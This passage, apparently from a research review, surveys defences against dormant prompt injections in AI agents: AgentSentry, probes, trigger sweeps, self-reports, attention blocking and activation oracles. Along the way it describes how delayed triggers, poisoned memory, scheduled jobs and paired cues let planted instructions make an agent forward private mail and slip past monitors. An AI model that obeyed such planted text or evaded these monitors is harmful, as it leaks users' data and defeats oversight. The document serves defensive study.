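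In the standard AgentDojo tests, AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models and interfered with 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. The researchers also built a harder suite of 96 attacks, with workflows of 3, 6, 12 and 24 steps, split evenly between delayed triggers, poisoned agent memory and attacks spread over several documents. Eleven of the 96 attacks succeeded (95% interval about 6% to 19%), but this total pools all three kinds, so the rate for delayed triggers alone may differ. AgentSentry also interfered with 9 of 96 matching harmless workflows, and its protection weakened as the workflows grew longer.

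The rule about trends mattered most when the attacker left the recipient unchanged and got the agent to include material the user hadn't asked for. Without it, successful attacks of this kind rose from 7 of 48 to 43 of 48.

To handle the email example, a developer would have to add a check to AgentSentry after user messages. It checks the agent after tool results, but "thanks" is a user message and could lead straight to a call that forwards the mail. The planted passage must also still be identifiable, which it may not be after compaction. AgentSentry can also miss false facts. In a separate test of 19 attacks designed to evade it, two succeeded, both by supplying a wrong recipient as an ordinary detail, which left no instruction to remove.

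On harmless tasks, the extra runs raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the number of tokens by a factor of 2.5. In one set of attacked tasks, the agent safely completed 92% of users' requests when the text was cleaned and the run continued, compared with 55% when every alarm ended the run.

Another method needs less compute because it uses only the log and doesn't re-run anything. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to label each step of a run as harmless, the point where an injection entered, serving the attacker, or containing an injection that the agent resisted. The model detected 93.2% of the attacks in which the agent acted some steps after reading the instruction, compared with 17.1% for a simple baseline based on features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted.

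All the runs were synthetic, had 3 to 11 steps and came from a single generator. The fictional users' details alone were enough to classify 86% of runs correctly, so the model may have relied partly on such clues. The model also counts a run as compromised only once the agent has acted. It could therefore help an investigator find which email to delete after the mail has gone out, but it can't show that an agent has a dormant instruction triggered by "thanks".

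### Trying possible triggers on copies

A defender can try to find a dormant instruction by setting it off safely. The defender saves the conversation, makes many copies with simulated tools, and adds a different possible trigger to each one. If a copy then forwards private mail, for example, the defender repeats the trial without the suspect text to check whether that text was responsible.

Suppose the list has a probability *c* of containing the real trigger, and the agent acts on that trigger with probability *p*. With *k* runs for each candidate,

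$$P(\text{found})=c\,[1-(1-p)^k]$$

If *p* is 30%, eight runs have a 94% chance of producing the action at least once. Testing 200 candidates eight times each, both with and without the suspect text, takes 3,200 runs. But if the list has only a 60% chance of containing the trigger, the defender has a 57% chance of finding the instruction, and more runs can't raise that above 60%.

A short list would include "thanks" and "bye", the kind of trigger that worked best in the explosive-prompt experiments, but an attacker who expected the sweep would choose something else. Li and colleagues tested conditions that combined two harmless cues, and the attacks succeeded in 78% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 72% on Qwen3.5-Flash. A list of 200 single cues gives 19,900 possible pairs. Other conditions depend on facts that a new message doesn't change, such as whether the user manages the company's accounts,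 so a developer who runs the sweep on a test account would miss an instruction meant only for the finance director.

Some triggers are outside the conversation. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) includes attacks in which the planted text leads the agent to create a scheduled job that a timer later runs without the agent. Adding messages to copies of the conversation would never trigger the job, so the defender also has to inspect scheduled jobs and any files that other programs read.

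A search can also miss a hidden behaviour when its prompts are close to the trigger but not close enough to activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a model trained to misbehave after a marker containing the word "deployment". The search produced several similar prompts, including the word "deploy", but none of them set off the behaviour. Conditional instructions may not need such a close match, because the model can interpret the condition's meaning.

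The condition in a planted instruction is usually written somewhere in the context, unlike a trigger stored in the weights. A defender could therefore have a language model list every conditional sentence the agent has read, then run a copy of the agent with each condition made true. This would also reduce false alarms from text screening, because the agent wouldn't act on many of the harmless sentences. In the example above, testing all 4,783 flagged documents would take about 77,000 runs, with eight runs per document that include the passage and eight that leave it out. The defender would still have to decide whether the user would want the actions the agent does take, since an agent might also send an invoice to accounts because a colleague's email said to. No published study seems to have tested this combination.

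### Asking a copy of the model

The simplest method is to copy the conversation and ask the model what it intends to do later and what would trigger that action. A model that prepares early may have a pending action to report, but one that connects the trigger with the instruction late can only reread the email and predict its own response. The answer may also fail to match the model's behaviour, as with Leong's coding agents that called an instruction suspicious and then carried it out.

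The closest evidence comes from behaviours trained into a model's weights. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studied eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French after a rare marker or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. In three of the seven, narrow training had led to broader misbehaviour, and those three never described it correctly when simply asked.

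The researchers therefore trained a small add-on for each model. They found a direction associated with the hidden behaviour by comparing the model's activations on its training prompts with those on neutral prompts. The add-on keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second training term keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because otherwise it might start replying in French.

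They asked 100 questions five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier add-on trained on many other models. The share of all answers that described an invented behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. In the French model, correct reports became common only once training had instilled the behaviour. This suggests the reports reflect what the model has learned and don't just repeat its training data.

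These results can't show whether a model would report the stranger's instruction. The add-on requires the model's weights and fine-tuning data, but an email doesn't change the weights or come with a training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński also scored only whether the model named the behaviour, not its trigger, and reports scored as correct often included an invented trigger. An answer such as "I sometimes forward mail when the user greets me" would count as correct even if the real trigger were "thanks".

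*Spilling the Beans* (2025) is closer in one respect, because it put the hidden objectives in the context, along with instructions to conceal them. Training GPT-4.1 to report such objectives made it admit them more often, but did not significantly change how often it carried them out. An honest answer could therefore warn a monitor without making the agent safer. However, these objectives applied during the task and did not depend on a later trigger.

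A direct test would involve asking the agent the question in three sets of copied conversations before the trigger arrives. One set would contain the planted instruction, another a harmless conditional request from the user, and the third neither. The experimenter would then send the trigger in other copies of the same conversations, without having asked the question. Questioning would be worthwhile only if the answers were better than a scan of the email at predicting which agents acted after the trigger.

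## Reading a dormant instruction from a model's activations

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether they downloaded them or trained the model themselves, can inspect its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. While the stranger's instruction is still dormant, the activations might show that the agent will forward the mail when the user says "thanks". Researchers can already tell from activations that an agent has just read an injected instruction, but no published study seems to have detected one that is still dormant several turns later.

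### Linear probes and TaskTracker

At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* turns a hidden state *h* into a score *z*, and the score into a probability *p*:

$$z=w\cdot h+b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe learns only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researcher labels each training example *y* = 1 if the property is present and *y* = 0 if it isn't, then adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average of

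$$-[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The model itself stays the same. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a way to find out what information a model's layers contain, and researchers later adapted them as safety monitors. They cost little to run because the model has already computed the hidden states.

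Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this method to detect injected instructions. Their tool, TaskTracker, takes two readings at the last token of the prompt, one with only the user's request and one with the request and a retrieved document. Both prompts also ask the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The probe uses the difference:

$$\Delta h=h(\text{request and document})-h(\text{request})$$

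At the best layer, the probe separated clean documents from poisoned ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested. Its training data contained only harmless injected tasks, but the test data included malicious ones. In one model, Phi-3 3.8B, the probe could also distinguish a question addressed to the model from the same question worked into ordinary prose. It scored 0.577 on this test at layer 7 and 0.989 at layer 15.

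TaskTracker's signal was about equally strong whether or not the model did the injected task, so it detects that the model has registered a request but doesn't predict whether the model will carry it out. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest running the check only when outside material arrives. In the email example, TaskTracker would run when the agent opened the email but not when the user followed up with "thanks", which brings in no new data.

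### Injected text in the latest tool result

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended probing to agents that work over many steps. The researchers tested eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters on AgentDojo, and read the hidden state just before each of the agent's replies. They trained the probes on eight combinations of setting, attack and system prompt. In the strictest test, where all three were new, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer by its score on this test.

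These probes are of limited use for studying dormancy because a moment counts as positive only if the *latest* tool result contains an injection. The label is positive after the agent reads the stranger's email but becomes negative if the agent then looks up a train time, even if the instruction to forward the mail is still pending. Training therefore pushes the probe towards low scores during dormancy, so a low score at turn six is not evidence that the agent has dropped the instruction.

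Dong and colleagues also found that an agent can fail to act on information in its hidden states. Qwen3-8B had a strong signal, yet 47.2% of attacks on it succeeded in a set of hard cases. In many of the flagged turns where defensive reasoning failed, the agent either never mentioned the risk in its written reasoning or mentioned it without changing its next action. The signal was already present in two base models, before the training that turns them into assistants.

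The researchers used the probe to close this gap. When its score exceeds 0.5, the software begins the agent's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. This reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B to 2.9%, while completion of ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 65.6% to 69.1%. Adding the warning at every turn gave similar protection but reduced task completion to 54.3%. Once triggered, the warning stays active for the next three turns. It would therefore expire before an instruction triggered ten turns later, unless the probe's score exceeded 0.5 again in the meantime.

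A small open model can also read another agent's log. When Qwen3-8B processed logs from other models, its probe did about as well as those models' own probes. A developer could use this to screen a closed model's inputs, but the probe would show what Qwen3-8B detects in the text, not whether the closed model has adopted the instruction.

### What else a probe can learn

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a classifier can do well on this kind of test without using the model. They trained one on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation, the number of messages and the length of the latest tool result. It scored 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. AgentDojo places its injections at predictable moments, and the injections usually make the tool result longer.

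To remove these clues, the researchers compared each attack with other text at the same moment of the same task. They then retrained the probe with *matched negatives*, which were clean twins of the attacks and harmless notices in the attacks' formatting. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across six models, at the default threshold:

| What the agent has just read | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar | Standard, new applications | Matched, new |
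|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacker's request as plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Only the last row contains attacks, so the figures in the other rows should be low. In familiar applications, if 1% of tool results carried an attack, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million results to a slower second check, and the retrained probe would send about 74,000. But in new applications, the retrained probe missed many more plain-text attacks. With thresholds set on a new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probe caught 74%.

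A simple classifier of the words in the tool result, trained on the same data, separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the retrained probe. A high score therefore doesn't show that the probe has found anything in the model that a reader couldn't find in the text. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more extreme case in an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, where a probe with a near-perfect headline score could not tell an injection from a scrambled version of it (0.489).

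A dormancy probe would be even more likely to rely on these shortcuts. A conversation with a pending instruction is always longer than the same conversation before the agent read the email, so a probe could score well by measuring length. Kale and Vishwanath also note that their labels mark whether the agent was exposed to injected text, not whether it obeyed it.

### A readable signal need not drive the action

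Even if a probe avoids all these shortcuts, the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Activation patching* can test this by copying part of a hidden state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first trained probes to tell whether a piece of text was an instruction to carry out or data to process. For example, the same sum appeared after "Execute this request" and after "Summarize this note", with and without quotation marks. The probes scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, even when the link between quotation marks and the text's role was reversed between training and testing. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored close to chance.

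They then took the direction *d*, scaled to length one, from the average hidden state for data to the average for instructions. To patch a run, they replaced only the part of its hidden state *h* that lies along *d* with the same part of a donor run's state *h*<sup>D</sup>:

$$h'=h+d\,\bigl(d\cdot(h^{D}-h)\bigr)$$

Each of 100 pairs contained one request that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator. Patching at layers 8, 12 and 16 of Qwen never changed the choice of tool, but patching at layers 18, 20 and 22 changed it in 82%, 96% and 98% of pairs. Patching everything except the part along *d* changed the choice in at most 7% of pairs. The role of the text was therefore readable at layers where editing that signal did not yet affect the choice.

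The late result is harder to interpret. Both requests in a pair were real instructions from the user, so the patch changed which tool the model chose without turning an instruction into data. By those layers, *d* may also carry information about the tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a successful edit doesn't show how an unedited model uses the direction. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, editing along a role direction left the attack success rate close to its baseline of 34.6%, while editing along a direction computed from hijacked and resisted runs on those tasks reduced it to 21.2%.

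Their other edits suggest that a delay would cause further problems. A direction learned from attacks through memory cut the success rate of those attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% but had little effect on attacks through tool results. An edit designed for the email might therefore stop working once the agent had copied the request into its notes. In AgentDojo runs with at least three steps, 84.1% of attacks still succeeded after a single token was edited at layer 24, compared with 25% in one-step runs. Across runs of all lengths, editing every token of the tool result reduced the rate from 54.2% to 32.3%. The model may have recovered the instruction from tokens that the single-token edit left unchanged.

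### Attention to the planted text

In *Hidden in Memory*, the study of false memories, Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of six open models. Their best single-layer probes, which were slightly more flexible than linear ones, separated documents containing a memory attack from benign documents with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99. A probe trained on one model performed near chance on another, but after the researchers rotated the two models' activations into alignment, it scored 0.74 to 0.85 on nearly all pairs. The benign documents contained no attack, so a probe could have done well by detecting any text that resembled an instruction.

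Every vulnerable model attended more to the planted text in successful attacks than in failed ones. In the researchers' scaled units, Qwen-3.6-35B averaged 1.4 for successful attacks and 0.8 for failed ones, and Gemma-4-26B averaged 0.8 and 0.5. But GPT-OSS-20B also attended noticeably to the planted text, and it never saved the false memory. These measurements come from the session in which the model read the document. They could help a monitor stop the agent from saving the memory, but they don't show what happens in later sessions.

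A detector called Attention Tracker relies on attention alone. For selected attention heads, it measures how much attention the last token pays to the user's request, *A*(*I*), and to the outside data, *A*(*D*):

$$F=\frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

A low *F* suggests that something in the data has drawn the model away from the user's task. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this method on only 51 AgentDojo cases and found that it was near chance for most model families, because long tool results disrupt how it reads attention. A dormant instruction should be even harder for this method to detect, since an agent answering a question about trains has no need to attend to the stranger's email.

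### Turning activations into sentences

*PRISM* (2026) points out that a probe can raise an alarm but can't identify the instruction that caused it, and instead tries to recover a model's full set of instructions in words. If this recovered the condition and action of a dormant instruction, the user would know what to cancel.

There are two main ways to get text from activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In a *natural language autoencoder*, which needs no question, one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

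In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used such an autoencoder to monitor Gemma-3-27B as it answered questions about patients. In one test, text hidden in a discharge letter made the model write a reassuring summary that left out the patient's illnesses. Another model, which did not see the letter, judged either the summary or the autoencoder's description of the activations. It flagged 49 of 50 attacks from the descriptions and 2 of 50 from the summaries. Two physicians also flagged almost none of the answers in this task. With clean letters, the judge flagged at most 2 of 50 cases from either source.

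The method did much worse on injections that imitated the chat format's control markers to get the model to recommend a particular drug. Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 cases, but the judge flagged only 7 from the descriptions and none from the answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged 6 of 50, the same number as with clean letters. Even in the best result, the model was following the instruction as it wrote, and an instruction that does not yet affect the answer may leave a much weaker trace.

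An activation oracle can work out the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. This problem matters especially for dormancy because the stranger's instruction is in the context, so an oracle that reports it may only have recovered the words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this *text inversion* and also reports that oracles frequently invent details. On a task about a secret word, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Sampling ten answers and keeping only cases where at least eight agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

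An oracle's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gave an oracle activations from a model that was recommending a walk to the car wash. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked openly what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked, with the same activations, whether the model would say walk or drive. If an oracle reports no pending instruction, the auditor therefore needs to know that the same question detects an instruction in a conversation where one is known to be pending.

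Training an oracle on the model it will monitor can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to use a secret word without saying it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with that secret word recovered it only 35% of the time, although a probe could still find the word inside the oracles. The word had been present throughout their training, and they had learned not to report it. An oracle trained on an agent with a constant standing instruction might likewise learn not to report that instruction.

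Autoencoders also produce descriptions that contain unsupported claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that more training with the usual method makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds such claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced these claims and adapted the method to long transcripts, as a search for dormant instructions would require. They also found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tests.

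### A probe test for dormancy

A dormancy probe should respond to whether an instruction is still pending, and its test must hold everything else constant. Bei and colleagues distinguish between intentions that are *pending*, *ready* for action, and already *issued* by the agent. During dormancy, the user's request about Ana's report is pending but not ready.

The proposed test starts with two harmless requests from the user. The agent should send Ana's report to the board when it arrives, and Ben's invoice to the accounts team when it arrives. A later event then changes the status of one request. In a matching conversation the names are swapped, so Ana's request stays pending:

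| Comparison | Ana's request is no longer pending, or never was | Ana's request is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | "Keep the request about Ben and drop the one about Ana" | "Keep the request about Ana and drop the one about Ben" |
| Completed | Ana's report arrives and the agent sends it, while Ben's invoice is late | Ben's invoice arrives and the agent sends it, while Ana's report is late |
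| Quoted | The user wants Ben's request carried out and Ana's only translated | The user wants Ana's request carried out and Ben's only translated |

The two members of each pair have nearly the same words, length and number of turns, so a classifier that counts words or uses Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers should do no better than chance. If it does better, the pairs need to be revised before anyone trains a probe on them.

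Several unrelated turns follow, with the same scripted replies in both conversations. The experimenter reads the hidden state just before every reply, where Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal for injected text. *Before the Choice* (2026) reads activations at a similar point and repeats each reading 20 times to check that it is reproducible. Its probe compares the activation with a representation of each possible answer. A similar probe could identify the pending request by comparing the activation with a representation of each request, including requests it wasn't trained on. The test conversations should use new requests and longer delays than those used for training.

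Reading only the tokens of the original request would not work, because a later cancellation can't change their hidden states.

If the probe separates pending requests from the other three kinds at every unrelated turn, the agent carries their status forward, and an early warning is possible. If the probe works just after the cancellation and then falls to chance, it has probably detected the message that changed the status. If it is at chance until Ana's report arrives and then succeeds, the agent may compute the status only then, though it could also store the status earlier in activations this probe doesn't read. If the probe separates only quoted requests from pending ones, it is detecting how the user introduced the sentence.

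The experimenter should also copy the conversation at each turn, deliver the report in each copy, and record how often the agent sends it. A useful probe would predict these rates better than a language model that reads only the transcript. For the stranger's email, the rates would have to replace the label "pending", because that label would be wrong if the agent had rejected the request on first reading.

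### Blocking attention to the original passage

A probe might find a pending instruction that does not affect the agent's later action. To learn what the agent uses when the user says "thanks", an experimenter can block its attention to the stranger's sentence at that point. Deleting the sentence and re-running the conversation would not isolate this, because the model would also recompute everything after the sentence.

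*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes a suitable method. It leaves the key-value cache untouched and blocks only certain links. In the attention formula, the score between a later token *t* and an earlier token *i* becomes

$$s_{ti}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}+m_{ti},\qquad m_{ti}=\begin{cases}-\infty&\text{if } t\ge t_0 \text{ and } i\in S\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *S* is the stranger's sentence and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the start of the "thanks" message. A score of minus infinity gives the sentence zero attention from *t*<sub>0</sub> onward. Tokens between the email and "thanks" retain any information they already received from the sentence. As a control, the experimenter blocks an unrelated passage of the same length.

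The block has to cover every layer and every token from "thanks" onwards, including the agent's reply. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains that blocking only the final token lets other tokens attend to the passage and relay its content. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), one or two layers of attention were enough for surrounding tokens to take up information needed to copy a name.

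A second version of the test stops the tokens *between* the sentence and "thanks" from reading the sentence, while keeping the written replies the same. A third applies both blocks. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows why all three are necessary. In a model that answers questions about images, blocking the direct route from an earlier word left 99.7% of answers unchanged, and blocking the tokens in between left 90.6% unchanged. With both routes blocked, only 25.3% stayed the same, so either test alone would have wrongly suggested that the earlier word hardly mattered.

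For the email, the results could mean the following:

| What happens to the rate of forwarding after "thanks" | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| It falls to the clean twin's rate when only the direct route is blocked | The agent has to look back at the stranger's sentence |
| It hardly changes when only the direct route is blocked, but falls when both are | Tokens after the sentence had stored enough for the agent to act |
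| It hardly changes with either block alone, but falls with both | The agent can use either route |
| It stays high with both blocked | The agent probably repeated the instruction in an earlier reply and is reading that copy |
| It falls as much when the unrelated passage is blocked | The block has disrupted the model in general |

The first result would not settle whether the agent prepared to act while reading the stranger's sentence or connected the sentence to the trigger only later, because it could have stored either a prepared action or just the sentence's meaning at that position. Patching might distinguish these. The experimenter would run the same conversation in two versions, with notes of equal length before the email. One note would introduce the email as text to translate, and the other as text to act on. The experimenter would then replace the keys and values stored for the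 stranger's sentence in the second version with those from the translation version. If the agent still forwards the mail as often, it probably made the decision at the trigger. If it stops, the original keys and values probably held something it had prepared while reading.
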